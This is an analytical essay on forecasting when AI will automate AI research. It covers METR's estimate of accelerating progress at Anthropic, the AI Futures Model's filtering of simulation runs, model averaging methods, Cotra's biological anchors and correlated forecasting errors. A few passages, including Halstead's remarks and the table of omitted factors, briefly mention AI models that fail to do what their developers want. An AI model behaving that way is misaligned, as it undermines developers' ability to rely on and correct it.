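Halstead adjusted both tails when he forecast how long AI would take to go from Automated Coder to outperforming top experts at virtually every task. He capped that interval at two, five or ten years in most of his simulations to allow for faster hardware research, which the model omits. He also gave it a 25% chance of having a six-month minimum, to allow for unknown delays.

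### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The next major evidence pointed to earlier dates. Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that Anthropic had invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff. METR published its conclusions on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the review with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held around 15 interviews, and examined data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and the use of AI.

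METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), describes METR's graph, in which the score rises by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards.

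That makes the recent pace 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analysing the same benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The confidence interval therefore leaves out much of the uncertainty at the low end, which comes from the choice of method. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

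METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it redacted this evidence because it could help other developers move faster.

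The public evidence can also be read in more than one way. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the released models alone could suggest a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, followed by a return to the old rate of progress. He thinks the unreleased models rule out this reading, and including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits quite well. A jump raises the average pace over the year without making later progress faster, so on this reading the current acceleration is smaller than METR's main estimate.

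METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a cause of the acceleration, but Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks that computing power for experiments probably contributed. If so, AI's share of the acceleration could be lower than 80%.

### A result that the model gave under 4%

Lifland and colleagues read METR's findings as an AI-driven speedup of 1.7. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. They calculated that this speedup was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts, the model-based distribution that used Kokotajlo's parameters, put the chance of a speedup of at least 1.7 in November 2026 below 4%.

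An event with a 4% chance happens one time in 25, so a single surprise does not refute the model. The result may also be less surprising than it seems. If the true acceleration is 1.4, as in METR's estimate for all developers, and AI caused 80% of it, the AI-driven speedup is 1.3. If the acceleration is 1.9 but AI caused only half of it, the speedup is 1.45. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, so the first figure would be at the top of his range.

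Some new evidence also arrived between the August forecast and METR's report. Mowshowitz points out that in late September Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. He was surprised that so many people had not expected METR's result.

Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the miss in both the parameter values and the equations. They described the analysis as highly preliminary and could not reach strong conclusions. A calculation by Cotra helps show the gap between the August inputs and the November result. AI can speed up work on algorithms, but that does not by itself make training computation grow faster. If computation keeps growing at the same rate, algorithmic progress has to more than double for overall progress to double. Cotra estimates that it has to speed up by a factor of 2.5 to 3. The growth rates from Ho and colleagues,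 sixfold a year for algorithms and 4.5-fold for training computation, give a factor of 2.8.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally,

pace of algorithmic progress = constant × √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power for experiments stays fixed, tripling the pace of research takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it, Cotra estimates that AI must be increasing researchers' labour by a factor of about 4 to 9. She guesses that the current figure is higher, around 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a factor of about 12.

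The same rule implies much smaller speedups for the August inputs. With Ho and colleagues' growth rates, doubling labour speeds up overall progress by a factor of only 1.2, and quadrupling it by 1.5. Reaching 1.7 takes just over a fivefold increase. Kokotajlo's median for coding uplift in August was 2. He knew that an internal survey in April had produced a figure of 4, but Lifland and colleagues thought that Anthropic's employees probably overestimated how much AI helped them. The comparison is rough because coding is only part of research and the AI Futures Model does not reduce to this rule.

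Even so, the gap is large enough to need an explanation. AI may have been helping researchers much more than the forecasters assumed, in which case they discounted the staff's reports too heavily and the August model needs new parameter values. Research may also depend less on experiments than the square-root rule implies, so that a given amount of labour achieves more, and the model might then need new equations. Or METR may have overestimated the acceleration or AI's share of it, in which case the model is more accurate than it looked.

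### Keeping only the runs that match

Lifland and colleagues estimated a February 2027 median for a Superhuman AI Researcher without first settling the cause. They kept the August model's parameter distributions unchanged and discarded the runs that did not match the 1.7-fold speedup. With Kokotajlo's parameters, fewer than 4% of runs have a speedup of 1.7 or more by November 2026.

The filter is a legitimate way to use new evidence, and it keeps the feedback from automation that simple extrapolations leave out. But judging from how the filter works, it relies on the part of the model that data constrain least. The surviving runs combine parameter values that the forecasters considered unlikely, many of which were intuitive guesses. Before the past year, nobody had observed AI speeding up AI research by that much, so no earlier measurements could show what usually happens next.

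FiveThirtyEight's election simulations were unrealistic in rare cases, even though its forecasts for most states looked reasonable. In the runs where Trump won New Jersey, he was at risk of losing Alaska. Running more simulations would have estimated that risk more precisely without correcting the error. The AI Futures Model may have no comparable defect, but reasonable medians in August are not evidence that its rare runs are realistic.

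Filtering runs against data also splits any surprise among the model's parts, and the split depends on the modeller's guesses about how uncertain each part is. Suppose the speedup is the sum of two independent, normally distributed parts, one for AI's research taste and one for its help with coding, and the total turns out to be 0.5 higher than expected. If the standard deviations are 0.3 for research taste and 0.1 for coding, then in the surviving runs research taste is on average 0.45 higher than expected and coding is 0.05 higher. Swapping the standard deviations would reverse these figures. The forecast could then differ even though the data are the same, because better research taste and faster coding affect later progress differently.

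In the AI Futures Project's median filtered run, AI's research taste had already matched that of a median human researcher by September 2026. Outsiders can check this by testing whether AI's research taste had reached that level. The second filter, for May, moved the forecast later, so many of the runs that passed the November filter had probably done so by an unrealistic path.

The filter also has to allow for METR's own uncertainty. One way is to weight each run by how well it fits METR's evidence, so that a run with a speedup of 1.4 still counts. As an illustration, suppose the August forecast was a normal curve centred on 1.3 that gave a 4% chance to 1.7 or more, and that METR's figure of 1.7 has a standard error of 0.3. Combining the two gives a best estimate of about 1.45. This result depends on trusting the August forecast, so someone who takes the miss as a sign that the model was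 wrong should stay closer to 1.7.

A forecast of 2027 has some support apart from the filter. Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated two sets of data to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Anthropic's figures on how many of its research tasks AI has automated gave late 2027, and staff reports of labour uplift gave mid-2028. Neither extrapolation includes further acceleration from automation, though the staff reports may be too optimistic. The filtered median of February 2027 is about ten months earlier than the first date and well over a year earlier than the second, so it is the part of the forecast that depends most on the model's rare runs being realistic.

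The same runs matter even more for later milestones. The forecasters gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Tadepalli objects that METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its findings cannot show how quickly a Superhuman AI Researcher would lead to AI that excels in other fields, where developers may lack the data they need. Matching the speedup of November 2026 removes runs in which AI research accelerates too slowly but does not test the model's assumptions about that later step.

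## Averaging several models, and what their agreement is worth

A forecaster who doubts the equations of one timeline model can run several and combine their results, which statisticians call model averaging. Averaging widens a forecast when the models disagree, but it cannot correct an error they all share.

### How disagreement widens a forecast

The usual combination is a mixture. The forecaster gives each model a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the models' probabilities for every date. The mixture's spread has two parts:

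variance of the mixture = average variance within the models + variance between their means

Suppose three equally weighted models centre on 2028, 2030 and 2040, each with a standard deviation of 2 years. The variance within each model is 4. Their means average 2032.7, and the variance between them is 27.6. The total is 31.6, so the mixture has a standard deviation of 5.6 years, nearly three times that of any single model. It also has two humps, one around 2029 and one around 2040, and puts only 1.5% of its probability between 2034 and 2036.

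If all three models centre on 2028 instead, the variance between them is zero and the mixture's standard deviation stays at 2 years. That is true whether the modellers reached 2028 by unrelated methods or all used the same wrong growth rate. If the models share an error with a standard deviation of 4 years that none of them accounts for, the real uncertainty is √(2² + 4²), or about 4.5 years.

### Letting data set the weights

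Bayesian model averaging sets the weights according to how well each model predicted the data so far. Each model's weight is proportional to

prior probability of the model × probability the model gave to the data

Bayesian model averaging works well if one of the candidate models is true and the prior probabilities are sensible. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) explains that when every candidate is wrong, nearly all the weight goes to one model as data accumulate. That model is the one whose predictions are closest to the truth, however wrong it is.

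Suppose an event happens half the time. Model A always gives it a 40% chance, model B always gives it 70%, and Bayesian averaging starts them with equal weights. After 20 trials in which the event happens 10 times, model A has 79% of the weight. After 100 trials in which it happens 50 times, model A has 99.9%, and the combined forecast is 40%. Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the two models is true, so it gives nearly all the weight to model A, which is wrong but closer to the truth than model B.

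Yao and colleagues recommend an alternative called stacking, which chooses the weights that make the combined model predict best. The forecaster leaves out one observation, fits each model to the rest, and records the probability each model assigns to the missing observation. After repeating this for every observation, the forecaster chooses the weights that maximize the average log probability of the left-out observations under the combined model. In the example, stacking gives model A two-thirds of the weight and model B one-third, so the combined forecast is 50%, which is correct.

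Stacking succeeds here because the two models err in opposite directions. If they gave the event 30% and 40%, no weights could bring the forecast above 40%. Yoo (2018) points out in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* that a weighted average also cannot reproduce outcomes that arise by adding quantities. If developers need three years to build enough computing power and then four more to collect the right data, the wait is seven years, but any mixture of a three-year model and a four-year model has an average wait between three and four years.

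Another weakness of Bayesian averaging is that a model's weight depends on how vague its starting assumptions are, even when the vagueness barely affects its predictions. This matters when modellers supply many guesses. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a modeller expects a parameter to be near zero, give or take 10, and the data put it between −1 and 1. Changing the 10 to 1,000 leaves the estimate almost the same but divides the model's weight by about 100.

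Yao and colleagues prefer to build one larger model, when practical, that includes the candidate models as special cases. The AI Futures Project did something similar when it put a probability distribution on how much the time-horizon curve bends, since exponential growth is the case with no bend.

Bayesian averaging and stacking both weight models by how well they predicted observed outcomes, but transformative AI has not arrived, so there is no arrival date to check the forecasts against. Forecasters could set the weights using intermediate results such as benchmark scores. But curves that predict almost the same scores six months ahead can imply arrival dates years apart, so these weights would be little help in deciding which arrival date to trust. In practice, forecasters choose the weights by judgment.

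### Cotra's weights on the biological anchors

The biological anchors report is a mixture of this kind. The table lists Cotra's weights and the median training computation for each anchor, as given in Epoch AI's *Grokking “Forecasting TAI with biological anchors”*. The three network anchors assume a network that does as much computation per second as the brain. They differ in how much experience it takes to show whether a change to the network has helped: up to 17 minutes, 12 days or 32 years.

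| Anchor | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Network, short feedback | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Network, medium feedback | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Network, long feedback | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| All of these are far too low | – | 10% |

The anchors span 13 orders of magnitude, and much of the criticism focused on the strangest ones. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that this hardly mattered, because the high and low anchors cancel out and the most plausible one is near the average. The figures in the table support this: the weighted average of the six medians is about 10^34.8 operations, compared with 10^34.5 for the network with medium feedback. At the growth rate Cotra expected, that gap equals about seven months of growth. However, the other anchors make the distribution much wider.

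The larger mistake was in the growth rate of effective compute, which was the same for every anchor. Cotra's projections implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but according to Astral Codex Ten it grew 10.7-fold. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes almost 22 years at the first rate and less than 12 at the second. Most of the error came from algorithmic progress, which Cotra put at about 30% a year but was about 200%. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, and wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. Adding more anchors would not have helped, because she would have applied the same growth rate to each new compute requirement.

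### Should forecasters average or multiply?

The economist David Roodman reviewed a draft of Cotra's report in April 2020 and objected to averaging the anchors. According to his summary in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, the anchors all measure one quantity, so Cotra should have multiplied the distributions together and rescaled the result. Multiplication favours values that no anchor rules out, even if none gives them a high probability. The table shows the results of three ways of combining forecasts from the models centred on 2028, 2030 and 2040. Averaging the dates means averaging the three models' 10% dates, then their medians, and so on.

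| Way of combining | Average date | Standard deviation | Chance of 2036 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities (mixture) | 2032.7 | 5.6 years | 33% |
| Average the dates | 2032.7 | 2.0 years | 5% |
| Multiply the distributions | 2032.7 | 1.2 years | 0.2% |

Readers of Roodman's review replied that the anchors are rival hypotheses. The first transformative system might need short feedback or long feedback, but it cannot need both, so it makes no sense to look for a value on which the two anchors agree. Multiplication would be right if the anchors were separate sources of information about the same requirement.

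The readers have the better argument about Cotra's anchors. Multiplying the models' distributions also assumes that their errors are independent. Three models centred on 2028, 2030 and 2040, each with a standard deviation of 2 years, are hard to reconcile, and at least one of those standard deviations is probably too small. Roodman mostly wanted modellers to ask why their frameworks disagree, which is useful whichever formula they choose. Asking this led him to a single framework in which training a network corresponds to an animal's learning, and researchers' search for better designs corresponds to evolution.

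### Epoch AI's comparison of published models

Epoch AI averaged whole models by different researchers. It asked its staff how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate, and used the answers as weights. Cotra's model received half the weight. Another 28% went to a model by Tom Davidson that leaves out the details of the technology and treats the history of AI research as a series of failed attempts. The remaining 22% went to three others, one of which forecasts when researchers could simulate an entire human brain.

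The mixture gave a 27% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a median arrival year of 2089. Cotra's model alone gave 47% and 2052, and Davidson's gave 11% by 2050.

These results depend heavily on who chooses the weights. One staff member gave Cotra's model 42% and Davidson's 50%, while another gave them 83% and 8%. Applied to the published probabilities, the first set of weights gives about a 46% chance by 2100, which puts the median after 2100, and the second gives about 68%, which puts it well before.

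Epoch AI found that the averages were even more sensitive to the averaging method. For judgment-based forecasts, it used the geometric mean of the odds instead of a mixture. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 50%, a mixture gives about 26%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 9%.

The judgment forecasts had a median of 2045, but they were not an independent check on the models. One was Cotra's updated forecast, which she derived from the biological anchors model, and another was by Holden Karnofsky, who had drawn on several of the models in the comparison. The forecasts also defined the milestone differently, so some of the spread between them came from the definitions rather than from disagreement about AI.

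### Three methods, one date

By August 2026, the AI Futures Model had three methods for estimating the effective compute an Automated Coder would need. The original method extends METR's time horizons. The AI Futures Project thought this method depended too heavily on a guessed threshold and on how sharply the trend bends, so the project added one method based on coding uplift and another based on revenue.

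In the uplift method, the forecaster estimates current uplift and its growth rate, and the model calculates the capability level at which AI could do all the coding. In the revenue method, the modellers fit a curve to the leading AI company's revenue and its ECI score. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in that score. The forecaster then guesses how much revenue the company would have when it first builds an Automated Coder.

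Each forecaster assigns a weight to each method, and the model mixes the resulting distributions. All three forecasters gave the uplift method the most weight because they were less uncertain about its threshold and thought its trend was closer to exponential. A reader of the August update commented to the AI Futures Project that the model's website listed Kokotajlo's weight on uplift as 49.9%. With his inputs, the uplift method gave a median of October 2027, a 10% chance by November 2026, and a 90% chance by May 2031.

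Kokotajlo wrote that the three methods "gave basically the same answer, independently", and took this as some reason for more confidence. His final forecast's 80% range was 15 months narrower than the uplift method's. The other two methods may have had narrower ranges, so his adjustment for this agreement explains at most part of the difference.

The table shows which methods various mistakes would affect.

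| Possible mistake | Time horizon | Coding uplift | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's human times for long tasks are wrong | Yes | No | No |
| Engineers overestimate how much AI helps them | Indirectly | Yes | Indirectly |
| Sales grow for reasons other than capability | No | No | Yes |
| Effective compute grows more slowly than simulated | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The capability scale misrepresents progress | Yes | Yes | Yes |
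| The forecaster's expectations influence the guesses | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first and third rows are the best case for treating the methods as separate evidence, because METR's test results, surveys of engineers and company accounts are different kinds of data. Readers pointed out that financing deals or trial projects can raise revenue while capability stands still, and that competition can hold revenue down while capability improves, but neither problem would bias METR's tests.

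Some entries are marked "indirectly" because current uplift is also an input to the simulation that all three methods use, where it helps determine how much AI is already speeding up research.

The methods also share a capability scale, the ECI. The simulation treats the ECI as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute, and the modellers even used ECI data to estimate how fast uplift grows. Surveys of Anthropic's staff put uplift at 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 in April 2026, which means that uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. The second survey concerned Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's long-term ECI trend, and correcting for this lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. The two surveys were also not fully comparable, because the first covered heavy users of Anthropic's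 coding tool.

The three methods can produce similar dates even when an error in the simulation affects all of them. Suppose they imply that an Automated Coder needs 28, 30 and 32 more ECI points. At the model's current rate of 15 points a year, the arrival dates are about two years away and within about three months of one another. If growth slows to 10 points a year, all three dates are about a year too early. The corrected dates would still be within five months of one another, so the agreement between the original dates would not reveal the error.

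Kokotajlo counted his comparison with the AI 2027 scenario as further agreement, because it gave mid-2027 if progress was at 75% of the scenario's pace and early 2028 if it was at 60%. The comparison uses measurements of progress since the scenario appeared, but its schedule comes from the scenario, which he helped write.

### Could the guesses have produced the agreement?

Kokotajlo said he guessed the parameters without working out the resulting dates in his head. The modellers tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, except that Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters. They acknowledged that they might still have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

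In the spring, before he used the new methods, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was already mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project. But in a reply in the discussion of that forecast, months before the August results, the project named uplift and revenue as alternatives to METR's trend. This makes it unlikely that the team tried many methods and kept the ones that agreed.

The choice of thresholds left more room for bias. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had included a simple revenue extrapolation that started at $20 billion a year, grew 4.1-fold annually and reached $100 trillion around the end of 2031. By August, the modellers were using a median growth rate of five- to sevenfold a year, and their threshold was the revenue expected for an Automated Coder rather than for most of the world economy. At sixfold growth, a tenfold change in the threshold moves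 the date by 15 months. The uplift threshold has less effect. In the simple version with a 5-month doubling time, raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds three and a half months.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that Cotra's model had enough adjustable parameters for social pressure to have steered it towards the 2050s, but admitted that this was very hard to test. A published list of parameters doesn't show whether an unconscious preference influenced the values chosen. Someone could raise the same suspicion about almost any timeline model.

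The results also suggest that the three forecasters' guesses mattered more than the methods. Their final medians for an Automated Coder differed by as much as 26 months, though the forecasters had also adjusted these by hand. If each forecaster's three methods gave similar dates, as the project's summary implies, then the dates varied more between forecasters than between methods.

Colleagues with the same evidence had not persuaded each other, which some readers found odd. Keeping their forecasts separate shows readers how much the dates depend on judgment. If the colleagues had settled on a shared date after discussion, the spread would have shrunk without any new evidence about AI.

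### How many estimates three methods are worth

Suppose n estimates of a date are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. Their average is then as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Three estimates count as three independent ones if r is 0, 1.9 if r is 0.3, and about 1.15 if r is 0.8. If r is 0.8, even an unlimited number of estimates counts as only 1.25. In the earlier example with 20 polls, the errors of any two polls had a correlation of 0.31, so by this formula the 20 polls counted as 2.9.

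Unlike Cotra's anchors, the AI Futures Model's three methods estimate the same quantity, so their agreement justifies narrowing the forecast somewhat. Suppose each method has a standard deviation of 2 years. Mixing three identical forecasts leaves the standard deviation at 2. If the errors were independent, the forecaster could reduce it to 1.15 years, but with a correlation of 0.8, only to 1.86. Nobody has measured the correlation for these methods. They share so much that a high value is more plausible than a low one, so a small adjustment, which Kokotajlo describes as "slightly more confident", is about the right size.

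Very close agreement can be a sign of shared error. If three methods each have a standard deviation of 2 years and their errors are independent, their dates will fall within six months of one another less than 2% of the time. If their errors instead have a correlation of 0.8, this will happen about 8% of the time. Independent errors with a standard deviation of only 0.9 years would also produce such close agreement about 8% of the time. Close agreement could therefore mean either that the methods are more accurate than the forecaster thought or that they share errors, and the forecaster cannot tell which from the dates alone.

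To tell the two apart, a forecaster has to look at how the estimates were made. Agreement is real evidence if the methods could easily have disagreed. That requires forecasters to settle on their inputs before seeing any results, ideally with different people choosing the inputs for each method. It also requires the methods to go wrong for different reasons, as Gelman and Kremp had assumed polls and early votes would in 2016. The August methods only partly met these conditions. They drew on different data, but the same person supplied the guesses and the same simulation turned them into dates. In November, METR reported that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress far more than the simulation had predicted. This discrepancy was in a part of the model that all three methods shared.

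A useful test would be to have three teams estimate the date separately, each using its own method and its own projection of effective compute. If their dates matched, that agreement would deserve much more weight.

### How many independent models there are

Few teams could carry out such a test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review published by RAND in April 2026, found few independent models or modellers in compute-based forecasting. A single person or team usually produces each influential model. Outside researchers had not systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or test other assumptions. Exceptions include titotal's critique of the AI 2027 model, which led the model's developers to find a bug that had shifted its forecast by nine months.

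Existing models also borrow from one another. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's Direct Approach both build on Cotra's model, so an average of the three would include several estimates of the distance to transformative AI but much less variety in the estimated speed of progress toward it.

Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can correlate their errors. But they argue that the shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears across independent methods. In surveys of AI researchers, the median for human-level AI moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

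That argument is weaker than it sounds. Survey respondents, Metaculus users and modellers all saw the same AI systems come out, and many of them read the same forecasts. Their shared shift to earlier dates carries some weight, because it shows that people who reason differently found the new evidence persuasive. It also means that they all came to see their previous forecasts as too late. The review is more careful about company spending, which it treats as a possible signal of early arrival. The companies that invest the most also tend to predict the earliest dates, so their investments and forecasts reinforce each other.

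AI systems could make forecasts more alike. Sarma and colleagues had three language models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, draft most of their text, while human researchers directed, checked and revised it. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested whether models from those three companies make independent forecasting errors. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to each give probabilities for 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions whose answers were already known.

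The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training raised the average to 0.78. By the formula, the three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, which would make three people count as 1.9 to 2.5 independent forecasters.

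The figure of 0.77 probably overstates how similar the models' reasoning is. Spiro defined an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If two forecasters independently give each of many coin tosses a probability of heads close to 50%, both have an error of about −0.5 when the coin lands heads and about 0.5 when it lands tails. Their errors then have a correlation near 1 even though they share no bias. Some of the correlation between the language models comes from chance in the outcomes in the same way, and the comparison with people holds only if researchers measured people's errors by the same method.

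Luck does not explain everything, though. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The Metaculus community's forecasts for the same questions had about half the models' average squared error, so at least some of the outcomes were easier to predict than the models' answers suggest.

Spiro also looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards the answers the language models later gave, but a general movement towards the correct answers explained the shift. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, so it could easily have missed a real influence. The three language models are also old by late 2026, and Spiro did not ask them when transformative AI would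 arrive.

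## What the models leave out

If every timeline model omits the same factor, averaging the models will not correct the omission. Forecasters exclude some factors on purpose, for example by making a forecast conditional on no government slowing AI development. They know about other factors but have not included them in their equations. The quantity a model extrapolates, such as a time horizon, also differs from the milestone people care about.

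Modelers often account for omitted factors by widening the distribution of predicted dates. This works when a factor could move the date earlier or later by similar amounts. But many factors could move it in only one direction, and accounting for some would narrow the distribution.

### Forecasts with a condition attached

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues clarified that their forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Their supplementary materials had implied that they allowed for political slowdowns, but they had not thought much about whether they did, and some had assumed the opposite. Comparisons between their forecasts from before and after August may therefore mix forecasts that allow for political slowdowns with forecasts that don't.

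A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event assuming something else is true. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance that a milestone arrives by some date if there is no slowdown in development, and a 30% chance of a slowdown that prevents it from arriving by then. The unconditional probability, which accounts for a possible slowdown, is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. Quoting 60% as the overall chance overstates it by 18 percentage points. If a slowdown would only reduce the chance to 20%, the unconditional probability is 48%.

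This calculation assumes that a slowdown is equally likely whether AI is advancing quickly or slowly, but governments have more reason to act when it is advancing quickly. Suppose they would intervene in 45% of the cases where the milestone would otherwise arrive in time, and in 7.5% of the rest. The overall chance of a slowdown is still 30%, but the chance of arrival falls to 33%.

In November, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", but in the same post they called for a pause or a much slower pace. The project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* describes decisive action by the US and Chinese governments that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation rather than a prediction, but its ten-year delay is far longer than the 26 months between the three forecasters'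 August medians for an Automated Coder.

A single wider curve poorly represents the delay a slowdown might cause. Suppose an AI milestone is expected to take 5 years without a slowdown and 15 with one, each with a standard deviation of 2 years, and a slowdown has a 30% chance. The average wait is 8 years, the overall standard deviation is 5 years, and the chance of arrival within two years is about 5%. A bell curve with the same average and standard deviation would put that chance at 12%, even though a slowdown can only delay arrival. The forecaster should keep the slowdown as a separate scenario with its own probability.

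Wars and supply shocks need the same treatment, since losing access to advanced chips would delay progress. Read literally, the August condition excludes a war that cuts off chip supplies. The November wording excludes only deliberate slowdowns, so a forecast made under it should include some chance of such a war. The forecasters did not mention one in the adjustments they listed in August.

Conditional forecasts are still useful, particularly to people who can influence the condition. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how timelines would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios, because officials cannot tell from a probability alone whether their decisions would change it. The August version of the AI Futures Model partly does this. It simulates the leading developer's training run explicitly, so the modellers can estimate the effect of policies that reduce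 the computing power available for AI. Someone planning a ten-year career, however, needs the unconditional probability, which requires a political forecast as well as a technical one.

### Known gaps in the equations

The August update also listed technical factors that the model omits or handles roughly. The table gives the likely effect of each. The middle column uses the forecasters' judgments where they gave them.

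| Omission | Effect on the date | Effect on the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Data as a separate bottleneck | Probably later | Fewer early dates |
| Poor judgment or misaligned behaviour that limits AI's usefulness | Later, if it improves slowly | Longer late tail |
| AI's research taste as evidence about coding ability | Earlier | Shift towards early dates |
| Higher expected investment since December 2025 | Earlier | Shift towards early dates |
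| Automation of hardware research | Earlier, mainly after the Automated Coder | Shorter late tail |
| Unknown serial steps in research | Later, mainly after the Automated Coder | Fewer very fast runs |

Eli Lifland's guess that modelling data separately would make the dates a bit later applies mainly if developers cannot fully rely on synthetic data, meaning data that AI systems generate. A milestone with several requirements is reached only when the last one is met. Suppose computing power and algorithms will be good enough in 5 years, with a standard deviation of 2 years, and the necessary data will take equally long, with the same standard deviation and independent errors. The median wait rises from 5 years to 6.1, the standard deviation falls to about 1.7 years, and the chance of a wait under 3 years drops from 16% to 2.5%. A forecaster who accounts for the missing requirement by widening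 the original curve raises the chance of an early date when it should fall.

Accounting for serial steps also removes early dates from a forecast. A serial step must finish before the next can start, so extra researchers do not shorten it. If such steps take up 10% of a research project's time and AI does everything else 100 times faster, the project finishes only about 9 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than 10 times faster. Brendan Halstead expected unknown serial steps because real AI research has many more interacting stages than the model includes. He thought they would matter most in model runs where AI goes from automating coding to surpassing top experts very quickly.

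The model also omits faster hardware research, which would shorten the slow runs instead. Halstead thought that including it would make the same transition quite unlikely to take more than five years. Lifland also shortened the transition in his forecast to account for the automation of hardware research, hardware production and the wider economy. These changes would bring superintelligence closer but barely move the date of the Automated Coder.

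Halstead suggested that the main obstacle to an Automated Coder might be "epistemics and alignment", roughly how well an AI judges what is true and whether it does what its developers want. Weaknesses in these areas have already reduced how much AI helps programmers, so the trend in coding uplift partly accounts for them. But if technical skill improves faster than judgment, these weaknesses will matter more and the trend could slow.

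Halstead also had reasons to expect earlier dates. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, matched expert humans in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. The timeline model does not use research taste to estimate when coding will be automated, but he saw human-level taste arriving sooner than expected as a sign that human-level coding was nearer too. The modellers had also not updated their input data since December, and he had since come to expect more investment in AI. Correcting for these omissions requires shifting the forecast rather than widening its range.

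### Tasks without checkable answers

A model can forecast a benchmark correctly and still be wrong about when research will be automated. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found is concentrated in programming and mathematics. Those fields suit reinforcement learning because software can check the answers, and progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

METR's November tests included two tasks that depend on judgment. In one, AI models designed evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In the other, they scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year before. AI is therefore improving at this work, though two verbal grades do not give forecasters a growth rate to extrapolate. METR's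 Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, answers no, based on early evidence from an evaluation called InnovationEval. This does not settle what will happen in 2027, but it is a reason not to treat success at coding benchmarks as success at research.

In its January note, METR reported that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks, partly because the models perceived images poorly. It also warned that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. An AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to fix.

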